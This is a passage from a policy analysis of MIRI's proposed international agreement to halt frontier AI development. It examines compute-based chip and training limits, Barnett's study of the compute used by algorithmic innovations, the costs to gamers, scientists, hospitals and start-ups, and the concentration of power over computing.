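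MIRI's draft forbids this, but an authority would have to detect it. Hooker thinks it may be infeasible to count the FLOP of a model trained on hardware that belongs to many participants. Identity checks at cloud companies might also miss it. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* describes how the checks in California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied only to a customer using enough computing power to train a covered model. The MIRI Technical Governance Team discussed covert distributed training in an April 2026 post, so MIRI evidently doesn't think a legal ban is enough.

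### Whether a limit would slow research

All these calculations assume that a limit on chips wouldn't change the rate of algorithmic progress. But researchers need chips to test their ideas, so the limit might slow the progress that weakens it. Barnett (2025) tried to estimate the size of this effect in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*.

Peter Barnett listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the long initial stage of training, that were used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in the three earlier models they were based on. For each innovation, he added up the FLOP of the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it and recorded the combined speed of the hardware. He then checked how many of the innovations would have fitted under various caps.

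About half would have fitted under a cap of eight H100s, and about half under a cap on total operations equal to the training of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Barnett notes that doubling a cap makes relatively little difference, so MIRI's limit of 16 would presumably have allowed somewhat more than half.

A few of his examples show how much the innovations vary. The H100-equivalents here use the chip's 16-bit speed.

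| Innovation | What it does | Hardware used (H100-equivalents) | FLOP used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of current language models | 0.09 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps numbers inside the model at a manageable size | 0.15 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads a model's training data structures over many chips | 51 | Negligible |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Does a standard calculation with less memory traffic | 2.6 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |

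ZeRO needed many chips but hardly any total computation, because its developers only had to show that the method worked across a large machine. A quarter of the 36 innovations used negligible computation. A cap on speed could have blocked some of these, even though a cap on total computation would not have.

Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The limit that MIRI itself proposes would therefore probably do little to slow the progress that weakens it. However, the experiments are getting bigger. The amount of hardware researchers used grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year, and the total FLOP by a factor of about 2.5. If this continued until 2028, the median innovation would use about 1,000 H100s, and a cap of 16 would restrict research much more often.

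His study covers only pretraining methods that companies disclosed, and its figures could understate or overstate the computation needed to develop them. They leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the real work used more computation than the papers report. But researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to save computation, and under a cap they would run smaller tests and give up on bad ideas sooner. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that a threshold creates another incentive to find methods that need less computation.

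Counting innovations is another weakness, because a few matter far more than the rest. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* presents a University of Chicago team's finding that the largest advances needed large amounts of computation to develop and validate. If so, a cap that allowed half the innovations might still have prevented well over half the progress.

The transformer complicates this argument. It is among the most important items on Barnett's list, and its inventors trained it on one machine with less than a tenth of an H100's speed. Its advantage over older designs became enormous only when others scaled it up. A cap in 2017 would probably not have prevented its invention, but it could have delayed the discovery of how large that advantage was.

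### The dispute over fixed thresholds

Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, wrote about training thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. She mainly argues that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changing too fast for any fixed threshold. She cites small models that beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B outperforms the older BLOOM with 4.5 percent as many parameters. On one public leaderboard, the best scores of models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years.

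She also argues that nobody had justified the chosen numbers. President Biden's executive order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data. At least one model had already exceeded it sixfold, and it didn't seem clearly more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data. It was also unclear how to count operations for a system that combines several separately trained models.

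Heim and Koessler agree with much of this. They argue that training computation predicts how well a model fits its data, which predicts its capabilities, which predict its risks. Each link is imperfect, so they call training computation a "very crude proxy" for risk. They still recommend it as an initial filter, because regulators can measure it cheaply, estimate it before training starts and check it without seeing a company's code. A model that crosses the threshold would then undergo tests, and the results would determine what the developer has to do.

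*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly defends thresholds based on computation or cost. They may be the only usable proxy until governments can evaluate AI risks well themselves, and a mistake does little harm if the developer only has to register.

Later events have supported parts of each argument. Hooker was right that inference would become important, and Epoch AI observes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training computation. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because later stages typically added about 1 percent to the total. Barnett warns that this share may grow as developers do more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers.

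But Hooker's examples mostly compare new small models with old large ones. Among models built with the same methods and data, more computation still helps, and Ho and colleagues based their whole estimate on the pattern they found within each Llama generation. Hooker's complaint that no deployed model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP was also soon out of date, because the largest training runs of 2025 used about five times that. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 165 above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

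Heim and Koessler's defence of compute thresholds gives only limited support to a speed limit. They say that stricter requirements should generally come with higher thresholds, and that computation alone should not determine the final restrictions on a developer. Moving a laboratory's 24 chips to an inspected building is a much heavier burden than sending a form to a regulator. They would allow some precautionary restrictions based on computation, provided regulators could remove any that proved unnecessary.

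### Moving the line

The obvious remedy is to make the limit adjustable. MIRI's draft lets the coalition change its thresholds, and the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend its threshold as technology develops. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* recommends dynamic thresholds, and Hooker suggests one that adjusts automatically to cover a fixed percentage of each year's models. She would also combine computation with other measures in a risk index.

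There are good reasons to move a threshold in either direction. Heim and Koessler call for lowering it as methods improve, if the aim is to keep catching the same capability. But cheaper computation and better methods also bring start-ups and universities above the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Evidence that the models already covered are harmless, or that society has learned to defend itself against them, would be another reason to raise it. The threshold therefore needs to fall at most as fast as methods improve.

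Hooker's percentile threshold would normally rise as the industry trained larger models. This suits a regulator who wants to examine the year's most advanced systems without having too many to review. A rising threshold would be useless to MIRI, which needs a limit that falls because it wants to keep a particular level of capability out of reach.

A falling limit on hardware would be very hard to administer. If it fell by a factor of 3 each year, it would halve every seven and a half months, and if it fell by a factor of 16, every three months. MIRI's draft gives countries 120 days to find and register their clusters, so at the faster rate the limit would halve before the deadline. Each reduction would also make it illegal to keep some equipment where it is, even though its owner bought it legally and hasn't changed it. A training threshold is easier to lower because the change can be limited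 to future models.

Limits on memory and networking help somewhat. The draft's cap of 1,280 gigabytes makes it harder to train a large model on a small cluster, because training needs several times as much memory as the parameters alone. However, shorter number formats also weaken this cap, because the same memory holds 640 billion parameters at 16 bits each and about 2.6 trillion at 4 bits. Slow network links prevent owners from joining clusters only as long as training requires a lot of communication, and newer decentralized methods need less of it.

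If the limit fell to one or two H100-equivalents, enforcing it would mean monitoring gaming computers. Barnett and colleagues rated how ready the technology is for each measure that a halt might need. They rated monitoring data centers "high", meaning that no technical obstacle remains, and monitoring consumer computers "low", meaning that no working prototype exists. They hope to exempt consumer computers but don't rule out including them if methods improve enough.

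### Restricting the research

MIRI mainly proposes slowing the progress itself. Its draft agreement would prohibit research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Barnett's results suggest that researchers could do much of this work on hardware too small to regulate, so authorities would enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and other means.

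The falling-line formula shows how effective such a ban would have to be. MIRI thinks a halt might need to last decades. For the limit to take 20 years to fall from 16 chips to one, methods could improve by no more than about 15 percent a year. By the slower estimates, they currently improve 3 times a year, or by 200 percent. Cutting the rate to 1.5 times a year would be a remarkable achievement, but the limit would still last just under seven years.

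It is hard to draw a narrow boundary around this work, although Scher and colleagues describe the restrictions as narrowly targeted. Epoch AI thinks that much of the recent progress came from better training data, which developers get by filtering web pages, choosing the mixture of sources and generating examples. Developers of permitted models do similar work. FlashAttention produces the same results as the method it replaced but speeds up both permitted inference and forbidden training. Allowing such work would leave a large gap in the restrictions, while a ban would also cover a lot of ordinary software engineering.

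Enforcement would also apply to people. Barnett and colleagues list tracking where important researchers live and work, monitoring their computers, and designing AI models to refuse to help with forbidden research. They rate the readiness of the technology for all of these as medium or high, so the obstacles are mainly political. They acknowledge that their measures together would greatly expand governments' authority over AI development. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, impose costs on industry, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule.

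AI systems that can do research on their own would make the ban more urgent and harder to enforce. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software, so that capabilities could rise very quickly without new hardware. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of computing power would probably slow such a loop, but doesn't rule one out. If the loop is possible, a large declared facility running permitted models could be more dangerous than hidden 16-chip clusters, so inspectors would need to know what the facility's models were working on.

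MIRI argues for accepting these burdens because waiting would make them worse. Barnett and colleagues argue that targeted oversight now could spare people more invasive measures later, because governments would have far more machines to watch once dangerous systems need only a few chips. This is plausible if current methods are already close to producing such systems. If they aren't, a government would police researchers for many years to preserve a limit it could have set higher.

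## What the restriction would cost gamers, scientists and small firms

Preventing dangerous training may require a limit so low that it also affects people with no interest in training language models. A per-chip limit would affect anyone who owns a single card that exceeds it. A per-cluster limit would affect laboratories, film studios, hospitals and small companies that use many chips together, but almost no individuals.

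Nvidia's fastest gaming cards of 2022 and 2025, the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090, both exceed the US export threshold of 4,800 TPP. If the same per-chip limit applied to chips in homes, owners of either card would have to give it up or use it over a network. A limit set at the speed of one H100 would spare both cards, but if gaming cards keep improving at the pace between those two, one would match the H100 around 2033.

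### How consumer hardware compares with an H100

The table compares some products by TPP, using each one's highest-scoring number format and its speed without sparsity. The last column shows how many units it would take to exceed the speed limit of 16 H100-equivalents in MIRI's draft.

| Product | Number format | Speed (trillion operations per second) | H100-equivalents | Units needed to exceed 16 |
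|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 5 console | 16-bit | 20.6 | 0.02 | 770 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer | 4-bit | 500 | 0.13 | 127 |
| Nvidia Drive AGX Thor, a car computer | 4-bit | 1,000 | 0.25 | 64 |
| RTX 4090 gaming card | 8-bit | 661 | 0.33 | 48 |
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 4-bit | 1,676 | 0.42 | 38 |
| Server with eight H100s | 16-bit | 7,912 | 8 | 3 |
| Server with eight B200s | 16-bit | 18,000 | 18 | 1 |
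| GB200 NVL72 rack | 16-bit | 180,000 | 182 | 1 |

These ratios hold only for the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. At 32 bits, the usual format for graphics, an RTX 5090 performs about 105 trillion operations per second and an H100 performs 67 trillion, so a limit written in 32-bit FLOP/s would restrict the gaming card before the data-center chip. At 64 bits, the H100 is about 40 times as fast as the gaming card, so scientists who need 64-bit arithmetic can't replace an H100 with a few gaming cards.

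TPP also overstates how well gaming cards can train AI models. An RTX 4090 reaches its top speed only if it keeps its running totals at 16 bits. Training usually needs 32-bit totals, which halve the card's speed, while the H100's listed speed is already based on 32-bit totals. The card is therefore about a sixth as fast as an H100 for training, rather than the third that TPP implies. It also lacks the H100's fast links to other chips.

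Some desktop machines would reach the draft's memory limit long before its speed limit. A DGX Spark has an eighth of an H100's speed but 128 gigabytes of memory, against the H100's 80. Eleven would exceed the limit of 1,280 gigabytes and would have cost about $44,000 at their 2025 launch price. Three of Apple's 2025 Mac Studios, with 512 gigabytes each, would exceed it for about $28,500.

In both machines the graphics processor shares its memory with the ordinary processor. The draft limits "accelerator memory" without specifying whether shared memory counts. Scher and colleagues expect little effect on hobbyists because 16 H100s cost half a million dollars. But if shared memory counts, an enthusiast could exceed the limit for the price of a car.

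### A laboratory with three servers

A university laboratory with three servers in one building, each containing eight H100s, would have a covered cluster, because the 24 chips exceed both the speed limit and the memory limit by 50%. Even if the chemistry department owned two of the servers and the physics department owned the third, they would apparently still count as one cluster under the draft, because they are in the same place.

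Since the draft forbids splitting an existing cluster, all 24 chips would go to a declared facility, where they would need about 34 kilowatts. At an assumed price of $200 a month per kilowatt, housing them would cost about $81,000 a year, or 11 percent of the $750,000 that the chips cost at MIRI's 2025 price. But the university would save what it now spends on power and cooling.

Being allowed to keep owning its chips saves the laboratory about $900,000 over three years. Renting 24 H100s around the clock at an assumed $3 per chip-hour would cost about $631,000 a year, or $1.9 million over three years. Buying the chips and paying to house them for the same period would cost about $1 million.

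Data transfer could be a bigger nuisance than rent. If a microscope produces 10 terabytes of images a day, sending them would take 22 hours over a 1-gigabit connection, or a little over two hours at 10 gigabits. A large research university probably has a fast enough connection already, but a small college might have to buy one.

### Fifty gaming cards in one room

The draft doesn't list gaming cards among its examples, so whether it covers them is open to interpretation. Fifty RTX 4090s have the same TPP as about 16.7 H100s, which is just over the limit. A film studio, an esports venue or a university classroom could easily have that many in one place.

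Two passages suggest that the draft would cover such a room. Its definition of AI chips includes graphics processors and allows for hardware designed for other purposes that works well for AI. The notes add that chips above the threshold need monitoring if their owner could configure them to train or run AI, and an RTX 4090 can do both. But the definition begins with chips "designed primarily for AI computations", and Scher and colleagues leave a more precise version for a later annex.

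If gaming cards do count, a shop with 48 boxed RTX 4090s in its stockroom would have a covered cluster. An apartment block where 48 residents each owned one might also qualify, since the draft requires only that the chips be in the same place. The draft would also end sales of gaming cards to households, because every new AI chip would have to go to a declared facility.

MIRI surely doesn't intend any of this, and careful drafting could prevent it. A rule could count only chips that one owner controls. It could also define AI chips by the features Scher and colleagues would use to identify them, especially large high-bandwidth memory, which current gaming cards don't have. But exempting all gaming cards would let someone assemble thousands of them for training. The rule could instead count each card by its actual training speed. If each RTX 4090 counted as a sixth of an H100, about 96 would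 fit under the limit, so the studio with 50 could keep them.

### Games and graphics

Someone with one or two gaming cards would not notice MIRI's cluster limit, at least at first. The limit could affect people who use gaming cards in bulk, such as animators and companies that run games on remote servers. Aguirre's plan sets a higher limit, with remote supervision starting at 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so even a studio would need about 3,000 RTX 4090s before the rule applied.

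An animation studio can render remotely because its artists can wait for a finished frame. Interactive work is harder to do remotely. A game running at 60 frames per second has under 17 milliseconds for each frame, and a signal takes 5 milliseconds to travel to a server 500 kilometres away and back, even through a straight fibre. The server must also compress the picture, and the player's machine must unpack it. Many people already play this way, but it works best near a data center, and MIRI wants countries to put AI chips in a limited number of places.

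A per-chip limit would make this delay unavoidable for players who want the fastest graphics. Under a cluster limit, they could choose whether to accept it, unless the limit were low enough to cover home computers. Barnett and colleagues list limits on sales of personal computers and gaming cards among the measures that a halt to AI development might need, and suggest that some consumer hardware might require monitoring.

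### Scientific computing

Taken literally, the draft's phrase "every supercomputer" includes machines without AI chips, such as Japan's Fugaku, which uses only general-purpose processors. The largest machines could stay where they are and keep simulating the climate or the inside of a star, under the same monitoring as other declared facilities.

The draft allows non-AI work but doesn't exempt it, so the scientist or the operator would have to show that a job isn't forbidden training. If inspectors reran 1 percent of all jobs to check the declarations, they would use about 1 percent of the machine's time. That is tolerable, though some simulations run for weeks and inspectors could repeat only part of each. The Cray in New Delhi forecast the weather for years under American guard, so scientists can clearly work under supervision.

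Scientists would lose more if the Technical Body confined a machine to 64-bit arithmetic to make it useless for AI. Many scientific programs use 32-bit numbers because they take half the memory of 64-bit numbers and can be moved twice as fast. These programs could take up to twice as long to run at 64 bits. Researchers who combine a simulation with an AI model on the same machine could no longer run the AI model on it.

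A chip maker might try to help laboratories by selling a version of the H100 with 64-bit arithmetic and none of the faster AI formats. It would have a TPP of 4,288, so 59 of them would fit under the speed limit, but with 80 gigabytes each, only 16 would fit under the memory limit. If the draft counted these as AI chips, a laboratory would gain nothing by buying them, even though they are nearly useless for training language models.

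Scientists who do train AI models would depend on exceptions to the training ban, because some scientific models already exceed its limit. ESM3, a protein model that the American company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, slightly more than the draft allows. The draft does encourage specialized AI for drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling.

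Even a permitted scientific run above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, which contains what the Technical Body already understands. A biologist applying a standard design to new data could comply easily, but the rule would be an obstacle for one who thinks proteins need a new kind of model.

### Vehicles and robots

A self-driving car can't rely on a distant data center. A mobile network could plausibly add a delay of a tenth of a second, in which a car going 108 kilometres per hour travels 3 metres. The car must also keep working if it loses signal in a tunnel. Surgical robots and drones near people can't rely on a distant data center either.

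The car computer in the table has a quarter of an H100's speed, which is far below the cluster limit. It is only 17 percent below a per-chip limit of 4,800 TPP, so the next generation could exceed that limit.

Fleets raise the same problem as the apartment block. Sixty-four cars with this computer would together exceed 16 H100-equivalents whenever they charged in one depot. The draft's exemption for self-driving vehicles doesn't help, because it relaxes only the limit on training, not the rule on where chips may be. A sensible annex would exempt computers built into vehicles, perhaps on condition that nobody can link them into a cluster.

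Barnett and colleagues describe chips that manufacturers could develop to run finished models but not train new ones efficiently. They rate the technology's readiness as medium, meaning it still needs significant work. Such chips would suit robots well and could stay in a car or a factory with less supervision. People could still use them to run dangerous models that already existed, so this option works only if governments act before anyone has made such a model.

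### Hospitals and firms that keep data on site

A hospital with one eight-chip H100 server could keep it, but replacing it with one B200 server would put the hospital over the limit. Its patient data would then go to a building the hospital doesn't control, and inspectors might rerun some of its jobs. Banks, law firms and manufacturers with trade secrets would have the same problem.

Scher and colleagues want their rules on inspectors' access to training data to protect health records, trade secrets and data covered by banking secrecy laws. They also want verification methods that reveal as little as possible about data on the chips.

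Hospitals would not obviously qualify for the lighter inspections that the draft allows for military sites, although a leak of patient records can do serious harm. Extending that provision to cover medical and commercial secrets would be a simple improvement.

Better technology could also help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes devices that would intercept data travelling between chips, or measure the chips' power use, and check the results against the owner's declaration. The analysis could run confidentially on computers that both sides trust, so an inspector would never see a patient's scan. These methods still have unsolved technical problems, and Baker and colleagues expect that people will be able to defeat them until researchers make substantial progress. They also warn that verification without enough restraint could expose sensitive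 information and hinder innovation.

One proposal would exempt smaller users by covering only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Under MIRI's usual assumptions, 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the threshold in the EU's AI Act. A government that wanted to control only runs of that size could exempt hospitals and university departments. MIRI's plan can't, because 1,000 unmonitored chips could take just 12 days to reach the amount of compute it would ban.

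Users who rely on a remote site could also have their work interrupted, because the operator would have to turn off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify. A company analysing last month's sales could wait, but a hospital using the chips to read emergency scans would need a backup system on its own premises, small enough to stay under the limit.

### Universities and start-ups

The training rules would affect small organizations more than the location rule would. Any training run above 10²² FLOP would need the inspectors' approval. A run of that size takes about 2,800 H100-hours, which would cost roughly $8,400 at the assumed rental price of $3 an hour. A run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would cost about $840,000. Further training of a model from before the agreement would be limited to 10²³ FLOP, which would cost about $84,000.

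Many doctoral projects would stay below $8,400 per run, but start-ups often spend more than that adapting an existing model to a customer's needs. The latest draft sets no deadline for the inspectors' decision. If a start-up had monthly costs of $500,000 and could do nothing else while it waited, a month's delay would cost it about 60 times as much as an $8,400 run. The Technical Body may grant a presumption of approval for activities it considers safe, which would remove much of this cost if officials used it generously.

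Paperwork also costs small owners proportionally more. If declarations and inspections took half the time of an employee paid $100,000 a year, they would add $50,000 to the annual cost of the laboratory's 24 chips, about 7 percent of the chips' purchase price. A company with 100,000 chips could hire 20 full-time specialists for less than a tenth of a percent of its hardware's purchase price. The operator of a declared facility could reduce the difference by handling the paperwork for many small owners.

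Small owners would also have to plan for changes in the limit. If delay would create a security risk, the head of the Technical Body could immediately change the size at which a cluster is covered, for up to 30 days, without approval from the United States and China. A laboratory with 12 H100s would be over the limit if it were lowered to 8. Some buyers would therefore buy much less computing power than the law allowed.

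In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay, Aguirre is more optimistic about start-ups. He expects caps on the largest models to push companies to make smaller systems better, more varied and more specialized, which he thinks would probably leave more room for new firms. He also expects a large market for hardware, because training and running small models would still take huge numbers of specialized chips.

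That is plausible under his own caps, which would allow training up to 10²⁷ FLOP. It is much less plausible under MIRI's draft, which would stop developers from making general-purpose models substantially more capable or much cheaper to train. Many start-ups would otherwise turn to that work once they could no longer scale up. Firms that apply existing models to medicine or industry would do better.

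### What would happen to consumer chips

Export rules have already led Nvidia to design chips that fall just under a limit, and a domestic limit would encourage this in a much larger market. If the limit applied to each chip, a gaming card that exceeded it would be illegal to keep at home, so manufacturers would have little reason to develop one. They could work more on graphics circuits that the limit doesn't measure, but games increasingly use AI arithmetic too, so players would lose some improvements.

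A cluster limit would mainly affect people who buy many chips. To stay under it, a laboratory buying its first chips could put 16 in each of two buildings, keep the connection between them slow and use the two sets for separate jobs. It would have to pay for two cooling systems and could not run one large job across all 32 chips. Another buyer might choose machines with less memory than its work needs. These choices would make computing less efficient and would not improve safety.

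MIRI's draft would also prohibit or control the design of faster or more efficient AI chips and advances in making them, because a cluster that uses less electricity is easier to hide. It could extend the same restrictions to research on consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently, if that research threatened verification.

Scher and colleagues expect monitoring chip factories to have little effect on other products, since inspectors can easily tell a phone processor from an AI chip. This is reasonable, but restricting research would affect other products much more, because manufacturers use some of the same processes for both kinds of chip. A ban on improving those processes for AI would also slow progress in phones and laptops, and car makers would wait longer for chips that drain less of an electric car's battery.

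The draft's optional cap on yearly production of AI chips would allow enough new chips to replace old ones and modestly expand approved uses. If demand exceeded the cap, prices would rise, and universities would bid against some of the richest companies. But a ban on large training runs would remove the biggest source of demand, so prices might fall instead.

Barnett and colleagues describe a plan that would go further, a chip production moratorium that would stop the production of new AI computing power worldwide. They consider it easy to verify because inspectors would only have to confirm that nobody was making new cutting-edge chips. If the rule applied to all cutting-edge chips, it would include those in new phones and gaming cards. Exempting them would make verification somewhat harder, because inspectors would have to check what each factory was making.

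### Adding up the cost

Scher and colleagues don't estimate how much their agreement would cost industry and financial markets. A proper estimate would need at least the following quantities.

| Quantity | What is known | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that would have to move | About 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 | The share in clusters of 16 to 1,000 |
| Cost of housing them | About 1.4 kilowatts per H100 | Local prices and spare capacity |
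| Cost of compliance | Similar inspections exist in other industries | Staff hours per site and per training run |
| Delay and loss of privacy | Which groups they would affect | How much work people would slow down or abandon |
| Training that no longer happens | The FLOP limits | The value of the models people would have made |
| Slower chip development | The kinds of research the draft restricts | The effect on consumer products |

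Based on the first two rows, if 1 percent of the world's AI chips had to move, housing them would cost roughly $670 million a year at the assumed price of $200 per kilowatt a month. Housing 10 percent would cost roughly $6.7 billion a year.

MIRI suggests that governments could cover part of the cost by subsidizing electricity for owners who moved their chips, or by buying the chips outright. At MIRI's 2025 price of $31,250 each, 200,000 H100s would cost $6.25 billion, though older chips should be cheaper. Compensation would shift the cost to taxpayers, and it wouldn't make up for slower work or lost privacy.

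The ban on large training runs would almost certainly cost far more than moving chips. Deloitte forecast at least $400 billion of spending on large AI data centers in 2026, much of it in the expectation of better models. If the agreement made a tenth of that spending worthless, the loss would be $40 billion, about 60 times the annual cost of housing 1 percent of the world's chips. This figure is only an illustration, but it shows why an estimate should separate the cost of restricting where chips are kept from the cost of halting AI development. A government could restrict where chips are kept but set a much higher limit on training, which would avoid most of the economic loss.

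### Whether the burden is small

Defenders reply first that remote use is already normal, which is true of most large computing. But the owners who would have to move to it could have rented chips in a data center and chose to buy their own, presumably because of price, delay, privacy or convenience. The satisfaction of existing cloud customers is therefore poor evidence that remote use would suit these owners. Letting them keep ownership of their chips answers the objection about price fairly well, but answers those about delay, privacy and convenience much less.

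The second reply is that these costs, such as $81,000 a year for a laboratory, are small next to the 10 percent chance of human extinction that MIRI calls unacceptable. Aguirre adds that waiting is much safer than rushing, because almost everyone can still enjoy any great benefits of advanced AI later, whereas a catastrophe would be permanent. He admits in *Engineering the future* that slower progress against disease is "a real cost". His "almost everyone" leaves out people who die of a disease before a delayed cure arrives.

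Anyone who accepts the 10 percent figure, and believes that the agreement would remove much of the danger, should accept the burdens described in this section even if they were many times larger. But each part of the agreement still needs its own justification. To justify covering a laboratory's 24 chips, MIRI has to show that leaving them alone would add enough danger to outweigh the trouble of moving them. MIRI argues that 24 unmonitored H100s could complete a banned training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 16 months, which is a good reason if training at that scale is dangerous. If the danger starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, the same laboratory would need over 130 years to reach it, and moving its servers would not make anyone safer.

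Even if MIRI is right about the risk, restricting an apartment block full of gaming cards, a depot of parked cars or a chip with no AI arithmetic would do almost nothing to prevent dangerous training. Clearer definitions would spare their owners with very little loss of safety.

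## Who would control access to computing, and the legal objections

An owner who moves chips into a declared facility still owns them but depends on an operator to run the building and on inspectors to approve some of the work. Critics object to this dependence even where it costs little, because whoever controls the buildings has power over access to computing. Cloud companies could hold that power, or a government could hold it over its own residents, or a few countries could hold it over the rest.

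### Cloud companies that compete with their customers

Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and all but Oracle develop their own leading AI models. A start-up that rents chips from Amazon, Google or Microsoft is therefore often paying a competitor.

Synergy Research Group put Amazon's share of the wider cloud market at 29 percent in late 2025, Microsoft's at 20 percent and Google's at 13 percent. In July 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that the market was not working well. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each took 30 to 40 percent of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched provider in a year. In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether to apply the EU's special rules for dominant platforms to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, aiming to finish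 in about a year.

In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get chips and skilled workers, and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about their partners.

These inquiries are mostly about fees, contracts and the difficulty of switching providers. They are weaker evidence that a cloud company would refuse chips to a rival, and Amazon and Google have so far chosen to sell computing to their rival Anthropic. AI companies do sometimes refuse access to finished models. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was buying the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models at a few days' notice.

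A speed limit would increase operators' market power by removing an alternative. A laboratory that dislikes its operator's terms can currently move its servers to its own premises, but under MIRI's draft it could move them only to another declared facility.

Governments could reduce this problem by barring companies that develop AI models from housing other people's chips. A US law of 1906 similarly banned railroads, which had been able to favour their own freight, from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. Many data-center operators only rent out space and power, so small owners would probably still have somewhere to house their chips.

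The draft's training ban might entrench today's leading developers more than its rules on location would. Those companies could keep using models trained with hundreds of times more computation than the ban allows, while a newcomer could never legally train one on that scale. Newcomers could work with models that anyone can download, but they could not catch up if the best private models were much better.

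### Governments that can refuse

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse centralized computing, monitored training and the tracking of researchers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to ban. With so few people to watch, the authorities could easily monitor each one. Every member government would gain these powers, including China's, which already uses extensive surveillance against its critics.

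Even officials who aren't tyrants could misuse a licence. The US government accepted a 15 percent share of revenue for licensing Nvidia's H20 exports, a payment with no obvious connection to security. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that President Trump lobbied Nvidia's board in November 2026 to reinstate its chief executive, while his administration was responsible for policing the company's sales to China. A government that also decided who could use fast chips at home would have many more opportunities to trade favours.

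Bills in Congress would give officials some power to stop AI work. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Kyler's *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort* (2026) explains that the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model slowed or terminated if it threatened catastrophic harm. Both bills are aimed at developers of the most advanced systems, whereas MIRI's draft would affect anyone with 17 H100s, including people who had never trained a model.

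The draft would also require inspectors from both the United States and China to approve monitored training runs, so either government could block the other's scientists. An inspector might refuse on safety grounds or in retaliation for a tariff, and the applicant might not be able to tell which.

### Countries without their own sites

Allied governments have already objected to limits on their share of chips. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped chip sales to 17 of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies. On the day it was announced, two European commissioners expressed concern and argued that selling advanced chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The Trump administration dropped the rule four months later, partly because it thought the caps would damage relations with dozens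 of countries.

Countries that joined MIRI's agreement could hold any number of chips in declared facilities unless the coalition limited production. But they would need suitable buildings, and University of Oxford researchers found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centers specialized for AI.

A country that relies on foreign computing can lose access to it because of other governments' disputes. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned Nayara, although Indian law didn't require the suspension. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

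Scher and colleagues want few countries to join the United States and China on the Executive Council, so that it can change the rules quickly. They would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would consider sanctions against those that stayed out. A country with neither chips nor a council seat would find this offer hard to refuse, but India has rejected this kind of arrangement for decades by staying out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

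Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would also promote research, access and the sharing of benefits. The nuclear treaty contains a similar bargain by recognizing its members' right to peaceful nuclear energy. Belfield's plan would still make chip imports conditional on certification, so its fairness would depend on who grants it.

### Whether a halt would concentrate less power than a race

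MIRI replies that the present course carries far more authoritarian risk than its proposed agreement does. Scher and colleagues expect a private company, perhaps in partnership with government agencies, to build the first superintelligent AI with little public oversight. If the company could control the system, between one and ten people might gain economic, military or technological power that nobody else could match. A halt would give governments time to create institutions that could prevent this.

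The argument assumes the company can control what it builds, which MIRI thinks is unlikely. If the company can't, its owners gain nothing, and everyone may die. That would be a stronger reason for a halt, but it doesn't help us compare how much power each path would concentrate.

The reply is weak for people who doubt that superintelligence is coming. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 2 percent chance of it in the next few decades, and a 50 percent chance that its owners would then seize lasting power. For that person, unrestricted development carries a 1 percent risk. By this measure, the agreement is safer only if the chance of governments turning it into a lasting tool of oppression is below 1 percent, which is a demanding standard for a system that would cover every country and might last for decades. Somebody who puts the chance of superintelligence at 50 percent, with the same assumption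 about its owners, sees a 25 percent risk and could reasonably conclude that the agreement is safer.

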